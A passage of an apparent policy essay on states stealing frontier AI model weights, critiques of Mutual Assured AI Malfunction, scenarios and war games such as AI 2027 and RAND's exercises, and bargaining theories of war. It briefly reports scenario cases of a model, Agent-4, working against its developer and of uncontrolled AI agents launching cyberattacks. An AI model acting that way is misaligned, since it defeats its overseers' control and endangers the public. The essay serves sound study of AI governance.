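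Delay also reduces e. Suppose a stolen model benefits the rival evenly over eight months, and an attack would stop all further use. An attack on the first day would prevent the whole loss. After four months, half the harm has already happened and the threshold is 80%. After about five months, an attack is no longer worthwhile. The CIA took more than ten months to notice the theft of its hacking tools, and a victim that slow would have no reason left to attack.

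The cost matters even more. Iraq could do little harm to the United States itself, but China has nuclear weapons. An open attack on Chinese data centres could easily cost more than the theft, and would then not be worthwhile even if it prevented the whole loss. Covert sabotage has a lower cost, so its threshold may be low even though it prevents little of the loss. At a cost of 2, sabotage that prevents a tenth of the loss has the same 40% threshold as the original attack.

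For these reasons the case for bombing a rival after a suspected theft is usually weak. But the same reasoning can lead a government to act sooner. Suppose a planner expects that destroying a rival's unfinished data centres would prevent 90% of the loss from a future theft, while an attack after the theft would prevent only 35%. The early attack is worthwhile if the chance of theft is above about 44%, while the later one is never worthwhile. A planner who puts that chance at 50% would favour attacking before any theft. Limits on chip sales serve the same purpose at far less risk, as would the sabotage that advocates of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal for deterrence between AI powers, want states to threaten.

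The early attack also depends on forecasting theft, which is harder than estimating what a rival already has. A rival that expects such an attack has reason to scatter or hide its computers, or to steal the weights sooner, any of which would make the forecast look correct.

The threat of retaliation deters model theft less than it deters a long weapons programme. Iraq would have needed years to enrich uranium, and an attack at any point would have interrupted the work. Copying a model may take weeks, or about 100 days under a strict limit on outgoing data, and the thief has what it wanted as soon as the copy is complete. If attacking is no longer worthwhile for the victim after that, its threat to attack is hard to believe.

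A state that cannot undo the theft of a model can try to stay ahead by developing better models faster. Suppose the drawbacks of faster development amount to 6 units, and its benefits to 20 if the rival has stolen the current model and 4 if it has not, because a longer lead is useful anyway. If p is the probability of theft, faster development is worthwhile when 20p + 4(1 − p) > 6, so the threshold is only 12.5%. Most governments that suspected a theft would reach that level of confidence long before they could justify an attack, and they would not need proof to act. But faster development would worsen the security dilemma, and if the laboratories were still poorly protected, a rival that had stolen one model could steal the next as well.

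## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the problem of seeing a rival's progress

If an attack after a theft usually comes too late, a government may try to deter its rival earlier by threatening to wreck any AI project that gets too far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the best-known plan for this, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

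### The threat of sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy" defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It warns that a state with sole control of such AI could invent decisive weapons, or could lose control of the AI, and that either outcome would threaten everyone else. The paper describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next, as the most plausible route to superintelligence. It argues that no great power would wait for a rival to finish, so each should expect sabotage if it tries, which should deter them all.

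The name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a state that follows MAIM acts before the rival's project succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

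A state might first sabotage a rival's training run in secret, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list the theft of a rival's weights among the early covert measures. They also want states to tell each other in advance what they would do, to build data centres away from cities, and to accept inspections.

Data centres are vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest ones are too big and hot to bury easily. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that found leading American sites open to spying and cheap sabotage. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, causing fires and power cuts, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The strikes show that such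 buildings are easy to damage, but they are not evidence that a state would start a war over a rival's AI, because these were commercial sites and Iran was already at war with the United States.

### What a state has to see

A state can threaten a rival's project only if it knows how far the project has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold raised four difficulties with judging a rival's progress, though he otherwise finds Mutual Assured AI Malfunction compelling. Hendrycks, who edits AI Frontiers, published the article there even though it criticizes his own proposal.

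Outsiders can most easily track computing power, chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose developers credited better algorithms for much of its success. Distillation and smuggled chips may also have helped, and a count of known data centres would miss both.

Progress may also come in bursts. If a breakthrough takes only weeks, spies may report it too late. A government that fears this may attack before it has strong evidence, and a rival that expects such an attack has a reason to strike first.

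Spies would also have to watch many places at once. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, plus others in allied countries such as France. He thinks China has the easier task because American laboratories have lax security and Chinese ones have close ties to a state that faces few legal limits on counter-espionage.

Finally, spying itself raises tension. Arnold sees a "fine line" between watching a rival's progress and stealing the secrets behind it. A state that wants to avoid sabotage also has a reason to feed foreign spies false evidence that its models are weak.

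These difficulties can lead to two kinds of mistake. In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpile advanced chips, concludes that China is trying to build superintelligence, and responds with sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. In a false negative, American agencies miss a powerful new architecture, and China gets superintelligence first.

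The chance of at least one false alarm grows with every review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side reviews the evidence once a month and that each review has an independent 2% chance of raising a false alarm. Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 52% for one side and about 77% for the two sides combined. Reducing that 77% to 5% would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 1,400 reviews. An agency can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but it will then miss more real projects.

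Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, and a gradual approach makes a false alarm less harmful, because the first response might be to sabotage a training run rather than launch an air strike. But MAIM also involves preparing sabotage in advance and treating it as legitimate, so a false alarm would more often lead to action. Whether MAIM helps on balance depends largely on how the victim of a small, mistaken attack would respond, and there is little evidence on that.

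### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published a critique of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in 2025. Mazarr summarizes their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat is hard to believe because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could also prevent it, which gives both sides a reason to move faster. The three expected the result to be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

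According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they also argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, the state may as well try. Suppose it would gain 100 from superintelligence and lose 10 if sabotage ended the attempt. On average, it gains by trying unless the sabotage has at least a 91% chance of success. If it would lose 50 from a failed attempt, a 67% chance would be enough to deter it.

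Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the scheme is useful even against a state that races regardless. The threat of sabotage would force that state to spend heavily on protection, push it away from the riskiest methods and reveal its intentions. In the example, this increases what the state loses if its attempt fails. But protection alone may not increase that loss enough, and the rest would have to come from escalation towards war, which the RAND critics feared.

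Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of a bid for total dominance, and describe sabotage as self-defence against it. Their argument holds only if the rival is making such a bid. A state that wrongly believed it was would be attacking a rival that had done nothing to provoke it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI, made more detailed objections. In its *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis checks the scheme against seven conditions for deterrence. Three of them concern the red line, the point at which a state would attack. The rival must be unable to do harm without crossing it, others must be able to monitor it, and both sides must understand it.

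Abecassis thinks a recursion makes a poor red line. Once a fleet of AIs is doing the research, other states might have very little time to respond. Laboratories also automate research gradually, so a rival can advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows even less. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

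He also expects sabotage to do little more than cause delay. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from their last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. A delay will hardly deter a state that believes permanent dominance is at stake.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive. However, a rival could cross a vague line in AI research without any outsider noticing, whereas everyone would notice if the American power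 grid went down.

Their reply is stronger on inspections, which could support earlier red lines that leave more time to respond. MIRI also prefers earlier lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or on concentrating them in data centres, because outsiders can monitor these more easily. Earlier lines would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

The scheme also assumes that Chinese leaders share the fear behind it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims and gives the first, which depends on how well Chinese leaders come to understand advanced AI, a probability of about 70%. If each of the other two were also 70% likely, given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have about a one in three chance of being right.

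### A rival that skips the training run

The debate over MAIM mostly concerns a rival that develops its own model. A rival with stolen weights can skip the large training run, which is the stage of a project most visible to outsiders.

| What outsiders can watch | A rival that trains its own model | A rival that runs a stolen one |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Months of heavy computing | None needed to get the model |
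| Chips and power | Needed for training and for use | Needed for use only |
| Research methods | Papers and departing staff may reveal them | Little new research to reveal |
| Published models | A rough guide to its abilities | No guide to the stolen model |

A rival that steals a trained model skips the training run, which gives other states less time to act. Suppose the rival needs four months to train a frontier model, and AI systems based on it need another six to produce superintelligence. If other states need seven months from the start of the project to notice it, decide and act, they finish with three months to spare. If the rival steals the model instead, the project takes only six months, and the other states are a month too late. The numbers are invented, but any theft that replaces a training run reduces the time available by the length of that run.

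The rival would still need a great many chips for a recursion, so theft does not make its project invisible. But a data centre that runs thousands of copies of a model for research looks much like one that runs them for customers. To tell the two apart, a state has to know what the machines are doing, which satellite images cannot show.

Sabotage also achieves less against a thief, who has no training run to spoil and may keep backup copies. To slow the thief down for long, an attacker has to target its chips or power supply, which usually means a more open and dangerous attack.

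Theft also makes a state's own progress riskier. If Washington let an American company build a superintelligence in a poorly protected laboratory, Beijing could copy its files and have a superintelligence too, even if MAIM had deterred it from training its own.

Two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage, because the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could very quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If they are right, stealing a model only a few months better than the thief's own could decide the race, provided the stolen model is good enough to start a recursion.

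But the prospect of theft can also make sabotage less attractive. Mueller makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He suggests that Beijing might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans be first to reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) and then using spies to steal the results. It would then have little reason to sabotage the laboratories it planned to steal from. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lose hope of sabotaging rivals or stealing their best models. If both points are right, better security could remove one of such states' reasons not to attack.

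### Spies who might be thieves

A spy who wants to judge a model often needs nearly the same access as a thief who wants to copy it. An intruder in a company's network might be reading test results, looking for the weights or preparing sabotage. The company may not be able to tell which from its logs, at least until the intruder starts transferring large amounts of data out.

Public advice to the US government makes an innocent explanation for an intrusion harder to believe. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI more closely, hold an exercise on when and how to stop China from developing it, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. A Chinese official who finds an American intruder can read those recommendations, and a worst-case planner in Beijing would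 assume theft or sabotage even if the intruder only wanted to count chips.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, notes the resulting tension between weak security, which lets rivals see each other's progress, and strong security, which prevents theft. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "implausible" that a company could make itself secure against a superpower, and think the attempt could escalate the rivalry.

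This argument does not remove the risk of theft that weak security creates. If Chinese spies can see enough inside American laboratories to reassure Beijing, they can probably also take the model weights, so American planners cannot rule out a theft. Even a small probability of theft can lead those planners to prepare for a much stronger rival.

The tension is only partial, because weights are much larger than most of what a monitor needs. The limits on outgoing data described earlier could make copying the weights take months, but would hardly delay a summary of test results. A company could therefore guard its weights closely while its government showed test results and chip counts to inspectors.

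A limit on outgoing data would not stop a spy from taking a description of an important new method, which may be only a few pages long. The foreign government would also have to decide whether the test results were genuine, and it would see only the models that the company chose to test.

### What leaders believe and what they could lose

Mueller points out that the AI race can lead to war only if it gives leaders a reason to attack and they decide that attacking is wise. Both depend on what leaders expect, so the real pace of progress matters less than their beliefs about it. He also thinks outsiders will struggle to track that pace precisely, and Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, considers this ambiguity the main source of danger. A suspected theft that never happened can therefore start a war as easily as a real one, and a correct intelligence estimate can prevent such a war only if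 leaders believe it.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in another chapter that leaders have less to fear than many suppose. Nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. An AI lead would change this only if it let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, or stop almost every one the rival used.

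Fearon thinks both are unlikely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same moment, without having tested the operation. If the attack took 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, they would all succeed only 37% of the time. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. IAPS similarly expects that even speculative AI-enabled attacks might leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

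If Fearon is right, a planner can assume an upper limit on the damage from a stolen model. With the best American weights, China would be a stronger competitor, but it still could not conquer or disarm the United States. Because the possible loss is smaller, a government also needs to be surer of a theft before an attack makes sense.

Nuclear deterrence does not protect against every threat from advanced AI. Fearon grants that an AI lead could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. He also expects AGI to make it easier for small groups to build biological and chemical weapons, and a nuclear arsenal does little to deter terrorists.

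Hendrycks and Khoja dispute the limit because they think a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They mention better missile defences and more destructive cyberweapons, but do not explain how these would defeat the countermeasures Fearon describes. Fearon's case is more detailed, but it reduces the danger only if leaders accept it. A leader who wrongly believes that a rival will soon be able to disarm his country may still attack first.

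### Strategies that depend less on good estimates

Some of MAIM's critics want the United States to prepare for several possible futures, so that less depends on knowing how far China has got. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals acquire them, rather than trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

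Much of this work is useful whether or not a theft has occurred. A spare data centre protects equally against sabotage by a rival eight months behind and by one with a stolen copy. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that resilience can be a competitive advantage, because a country's long-term gain from AI is what remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

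The main weakness of relying on defences is expense. Mueller acknowledged in his 2025 chapter that a state pays for most defences in advance, that they can slow its own research, and that an attacker can target whatever weak point remains. A government also needs some idea of the weapons it is trying to counter, so it still needs some estimates. A rival may also see heavily protected data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja advise against some kinds of protection.

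Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare society for harm from AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would give either side complete dominance. If so, a small mistake in estimating a rival's progress would do little harm.

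Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. His plan also needs better intelligence than its emphasis on restraint suggests. He wants the "maximum possible knowledge" of Chinese AI programmes, and a government cannot tell whether it has stayed level with a rival whose progress it cannot see. His expectation of gradual change fits research better than theft, since a rival eight months behind could be running the best American model within days of copying it.

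*Demonstrating Restraint*, from February 2026, is another proposal in this group. Restraint reassures a rival only if the rival can see it, and some kinds are much easier to see than others. Washington could let inspectors count the chips in its data centres, but Beijing could not show inspectors that it holds no stolen weights. Restraint can also help a thief, because if American companies stopped developing stronger models to reassure China, and China had already stolen their best one, its copy would remain as good as any American model for as long as the pause lasted.

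## Scenarios and war games about stolen or hidden AI

All these proposals rest on guesses about how governments would behave, and no government has publicly reported that a rival stole its best model. Researchers have tried to improve these guesses with scenarios, which describe one possible future, and war games, in which people play officials and decide what to do.

### The theft of Agent-2

The most detailed account of the theft of an AI model is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes, month by month, how AI might overtake people. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and its writers include a former OpenAI researcher.

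In the story, an invented Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind an invented American one, OpenBrain, in mid-2026. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. China's leaders must therefore either steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it.

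They wait. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's research on algorithms. OpenBrain doesn't release the model, but Chinese spies in the company know about it. In February, soon after OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to American officials, China steals it. An AI system monitoring OpenBrain's network detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The signs of a state operation are unmistakable.

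The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has gathered 40% of its AI computing power at a site with no outside connections. The theft is known almost from the start, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, DeepCent needs a month or so to run its computers almost as efficiently as the Americans run theirs. By August it is only two months behind. But it has half of OpenBrain's computing power, and its AI systems multiply its research speed by 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain.

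Those two months represent a large gap in research. In the scenario, OpenBrain works at about 3 times the ordinary pace when the theft takes place, 4 times in March, 10 times in June and 25 times in August. If the pace rose steadily between those dates, OpenBrain did about 60 months' worth of ordinary research in half a year. A rival working at 40% of that pace, the ratio of 10 to 25, did about 24 months' worth. OpenBrain had reached that point around the start of June, so the rival is about two months behind, as in the story, but the gap amounts to about three years of research at the ordinary pace. When research accelerates like this, planners who look only at the lag in months will underestimate their own side's advantage.

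The short lag matters most in the autumn, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a later model, Agent-4, is working against the company. Some want to stop using it, but the main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is just two months behind. By then the President has asked the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres as a last resort, some Chinese officials want action against Taiwan, and China's approaches about an arms-control treaty have failed.

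### Arguments and assumptions in the story

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue in some detail for the conditions that make the theft possible, and those predictions have held up well so far. They expected the leading company to reach level 3 on RAND's security scale during 2026 but to remain far from secure against states. The *Financial Times* report of December 2026 put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below that level. They also expected Chinese AI to be six months behind in mid-2026, which matches CAISI's overall figure for the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

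They give weaker support for the story's account of what the Americans know after the theft. The CIA took more than ten months to learn that it had lost its hacking tools. If OpenBrain had been as slow, it would have learned of the theft in December 2027, when superintelligence arrives in one of the story's two endings, and American leaders would have underestimated DeepCent for almost the whole race. Quick detection is still plausible, because a transfer of several terabytes is easier to notice than a conversation about algorithms, and a thief in a race this fast may care more about speed than secrecy.

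The story also treats DeepCent's two-month lag as a known fact. An American official who knew only that the lag was between one and six months would have had a harder decision about Agent-4. *AI 2027* explains why the American cyberattacks fail but offers little argument for why both sides then go no further than moving forces around Taiwan. The story could just as easily have had a blockade or a quiet negotiation.

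Their later notes are mostly about forecast dates. In July 2025 they made their median forecast for an AI that can replace the best human coders a year and a half later, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In November they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their medians had been somewhat later. A slower timetable would give companies more time to improve their security before a model like Agent-2 exists, and China more time to build chips. One of the writers also said in an online discussion that China might very plausibly have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, and that whether to include this had been a toss-up.

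The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge in October 2027, eight months after the theft, so both include it. The scenario has no version in which China steals nothing, or in which nobody notices the theft, to compare them with. A later story from the same group, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gives OpenBrain close American competitors but keeps the theft much the same. DeepCent is over six months behind, and China takes Agent-2 in an operation that is successful but "not subtle". Because both stories come from the same group, the second adds little independent support for the assumption that the victim would notice.

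### RAND's "Day After" exercises

In war games, participants make the decisions. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. Its reports on these "Day After" exercises share the main title *Infinite Potential*.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the game's format in their report on the Robot Insurgency scenario. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, without preparation. They usually play senior members of the National Security Council, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. They hear about a crisis, discuss it and recommend a response to the President, then repeat the process after an update. RAND picks participants for their careers and knowledge. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a different scenario, about an AI-designed virus, ten times with a total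 of 119 participants drawn from senior government officials, analysts and subject experts.

The Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to the problem of a rival whose strength is unknown. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs of it. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for government help because it has passed a test that it claims amounts to AGI. The players must judge whether China's timetable is realistic and whether the company is right.

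The players' sense of urgency depended on how they understood AGI. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require only that an AI match people at every intellectual task, while others stress how fast it could become superhuman. Players who have the second definition in mind have more reason to think that the first country to get AGI will keep its lead. In Two Moonshots, players who expected such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that might destabilize relations with China.

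Players' choices also depended on their views on safety. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who put the safety risks first were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China.

These differences fit the threshold rule from the discussion of Iraq. If responding means a loss of 20, a player who expects the threat to cause a loss of 25 needs to be 80% sure it is real before responding, while one who expects a loss of 100 needs to be only 20% sure. Two such players would benefit more from agreeing on what AGI could do than from better intelligence about China.

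In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, the United States suffers a huge cyberattack and cannot tell who is behind it. About a week later in the game, players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. Over four runs, players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. They concluded that the government needed to be able to identify an attacker quickly.

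Like a government that suspects a theft, the players have to respond when the right response depends on a fact nobody has established. Everyone in the game can see the attack and is unsure only who did it, while officials who suspect a theft are also unsure whether anything happened. Those officials can wait for better evidence more easily than officials whose power grid is failing, though they may have to wait for years.

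### Spies, lawmakers and an AI opponent

Other games let players choose theft or secrecy. Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019, is a strategic simulation for exploring how advanced AI might develop (Gruetzemacher and Avin, 2025). People play government leaders and company executives, using cards and dice. Players widely use cyberwarfare, especially for espionage. This shows that players readily think of spying when they are in a race, but the consequences of being caught depend on the game's rules.

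Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the game supports growing alarm that competition will push developers into adopting unsafe AI. The game is weak evidence that this will happen, because its designers decide how much a player gains by racing and how likely an accident is.

Members of the US House of Representatives took part in a war game on 21 July 2026 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, they came from both parties and two committees, and they played the US government in a crisis that began in the summer of 2027. An AI agent played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the lawmakers considered how to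 respond to simulated attacks on American infrastructure.

An agent like this can play consistently from one game to the next, and the game doesn't have to rely on an American to guess what a Chinese official would do. But investigators can document only the operations they discover, so an agent trained on their records may behave like the hackers who got caught. A state that successfully hid a stolen model would leave no record to train on.

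### What players and designers bring to a game

Members of Congress are closer to power than most players, but the President, with a few advisers, would decide whether to attack a rival over a theft. The officials in RAND's exercises mostly play posts they don't hold, and they don't risk losing a real war or election over a decision in a two-hour game. Players may therefore accept risks they would refuse in office. They may also be more cautious than a real cabinet, which would face frightened voters and angry allies.

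The Day After format also leaves out Beijing's reaction. Every participant plays an American official, and RAND writes both turns in advance, so a decision in the first turn can't provoke China in the second. The security dilemma depends on such reactions, so the exercises can show what American advisers would want to do when they are unsure about China, but not whether those actions would start a spiral.

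RAND designed the series believing that the United States will develop its AGI policy mainly by responding to crises. That may well be right, but a theft causes the victim no crisis while it stays hidden. A game that begins the day after an event can therefore cover a theft only once somebody suspects or discovers it.

Designers also decide what is at stake. In *AI 2027*, stealing Agent-1 would speed up China's research by at most 50%, whereas Agent-2 can triple its speed. The figures the writers chose explain much of Washington's alarm at the theft. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 to set out what America needs to do to stay ahead in AI, and they centre on access to chips. They are best read as part of the company's argument for export controls.

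### The comparison that is missing

| Exercise | Who makes the decisions | What sets off the crisis | What the American side knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | The writers | Theft of Agent-2 | Who did it, almost at once |
| Two Moonshots, six runs | People playing American officials | A Chinese AGI project, then an American company's claim | Not whether either will live up to its claims |
| Robot Insurgency, four runs | People playing American officials | A cyberattack | Not who did it, until the second turn |
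| CSIS exercise, July 2026 | Members of Congress and an AI agent | Chinese cyberattacks | That it faces Chinese attacks |

None of these exercises ran the same situation with both a hidden theft and an open one, so none directly tests which is more dangerous. Robot Insurgency comes closest, because the same players first don't know the culprit and then do. But by the second turn, a week has also passed, the damage has spread, and the culprit is an AI, so nobody can tell how much of any change in the players' advice came from learning the culprit's identity.

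A proper test would have every group of players face a China with the same stolen model and the same number of chips. Some groups would hear that American agencies suspect a theft, others would hear that both governments know it happened, and the rest would hear nothing about it, to represent a theft the victim has missed. Researchers would assign groups to versions at random and count how many in each version chose an attack or an emergency build-up. They would have to hide the subject from players beforehand, because people who volunteer for a game about stolen AI will expect a theft.

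Six runs would be too few to tell whether groups respond differently to a suspected theft and an open one. Suppose RAND had used three runs for each, and all the groups in one version attacked while none in the other did. If the version made no difference, a split that clean would still happen one time in ten. More realistically, suppose half of all groups would attack over a suspected theft and 30% over an open one. Researchers would need about 90 groups for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With 12 players in each group, that is almost 2,200 people.

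RAND has already run hundreds of simulations, so 180 groups is possible, but it could hardly fill them all with senior officials. Researchers who study nuclear conflict have built war games that work as experiments, with tightly controlled scenarios and online versions. Online games make it much easier to find enough players, but few of them will ever advise a president on whether to attack.

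## Whether open theft would be less dangerous than hidden theft

No published war game has compared a hidden theft with an open one, so the best evidence on which is more dangerous comes from theories of why states fight and from older cases. An open theft may be known only to the two governments, or to the public as well. The difference matters because the best argument for secrecy is about the public.

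### The case for openness

War kills people and destroys property, so two governments that agree on who would win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why they may fail to. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to hide or exaggerate that strength. A hidden theft gives the thief this kind of private knowledge.

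Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute something worth 100 and that a war would cost each of them 20. Both think the victim would win 80% of the time. The victim expects 60 from a war (80 minus 20) and the rival expects 0, so any split that gives the victim at least 60 avoids war. Then the rival secretly steals a model that raises its own chance of winning to 70%. It now expects 50 from a war, so it demands at least 50, while the victim, unaware of the theft, still insists on 60. Together they demand 110, so no split satisfies both. If the theft were open, the victim would know that it had a 30% chance of winning and could expect only 10 from a war. Any split that gave it between 10 and 50 would then avoid war.

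In general, if the victim puts its own chance of winning at v and the rival puts its own at r, no settlement satisfies both when

v + r > 1 + cᵥ + cᵣ

where cᵥ and cᵣ are what a war would cost each side, as shares of what is in dispute. In the example, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 1.4. If the war cost each side 30, a deal would exist even though the victim was badly wrong about its strength. A nuclear war would cost far more than that, so a hidden theft is most dangerous in confrontations that leaders expect to keep small, such as a blockade or a series of cyberattacks.

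Fearon's historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but it couldn't use this knowledge to win concessions. The Russians would not have believed a mere claim, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

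Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders inferred from a rival's unusually hard bargaining that it was militarily stronger than they had thought, although they often changed their minds about its willingness to fight. If China stood firm in a crisis because it had a stolen model, American officials would probably conclude that it was stubborn or bluffing.

Sarah Kreps makes a related argument in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, intentions and limits. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises. She would rather see AI develop quickly, and visibly enough for rivals to follow it through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. Her concern about uncertainty applies well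 to suspected theft, but her remedy suits ordinary progress better, because a stolen copy appears in no published results and adds nothing to the thief's visible computing power.

### What openness would leave unsolved

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which falls within the period Kreps describes, shows how disclosure can start a crisis. The Soviet Union had moved missiles to Cuba in secret, and the confrontation began when American photographs revealed them.

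Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, disagrees with Kreps about speed, though his chapter in the same collection doesn't answer her by name. He argues that fast competition is itself dangerous because it tempts companies to cut corners on safety. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their published policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Companies had sometimes held models back for months before release, but by then they were giving outside testers days or weeks. If Washington announced that China was running the best American model, American companies would have a strong argument for testing even less, so an accurate estimate could make them more reckless. Brundage also worries about worst-case assumptions and wants more verification, so he might accept Kreps's case for openness but not her case for speed.

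Open theft also confirms the worst case. Proof would not change the plans of a worst-case planner already preparing for a rival with the stolen model, but a planner who had thought theft slightly too unlikely to plan for would suddenly have to prepare for a much stronger rival. Even proof of a theft leaves its extent uncertain, as General Loper's memorandum showed after Fuchs confessed.

Even complete agreement about strength may not prevent an attack. Fearon's other main answer is that a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep a bargain later. Suppose the victim has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but the thief's use of the stolen model will cut that to 30% within a year. With the same prize of 100 and a cost of 20, an attack now is worth 40 to the victim. If it waits, the thief will need to offer it only 10. Both would do better than in a war if the thief gave the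 victim 50 permanently, but both know that the thief could break such a promise in a year. The victim may therefore attack even though neither side is hiding anything. It would gain nothing by attacking if a war would cost it 60 or more, and a cost that high is the main reason to expect restraint between nuclear powers.

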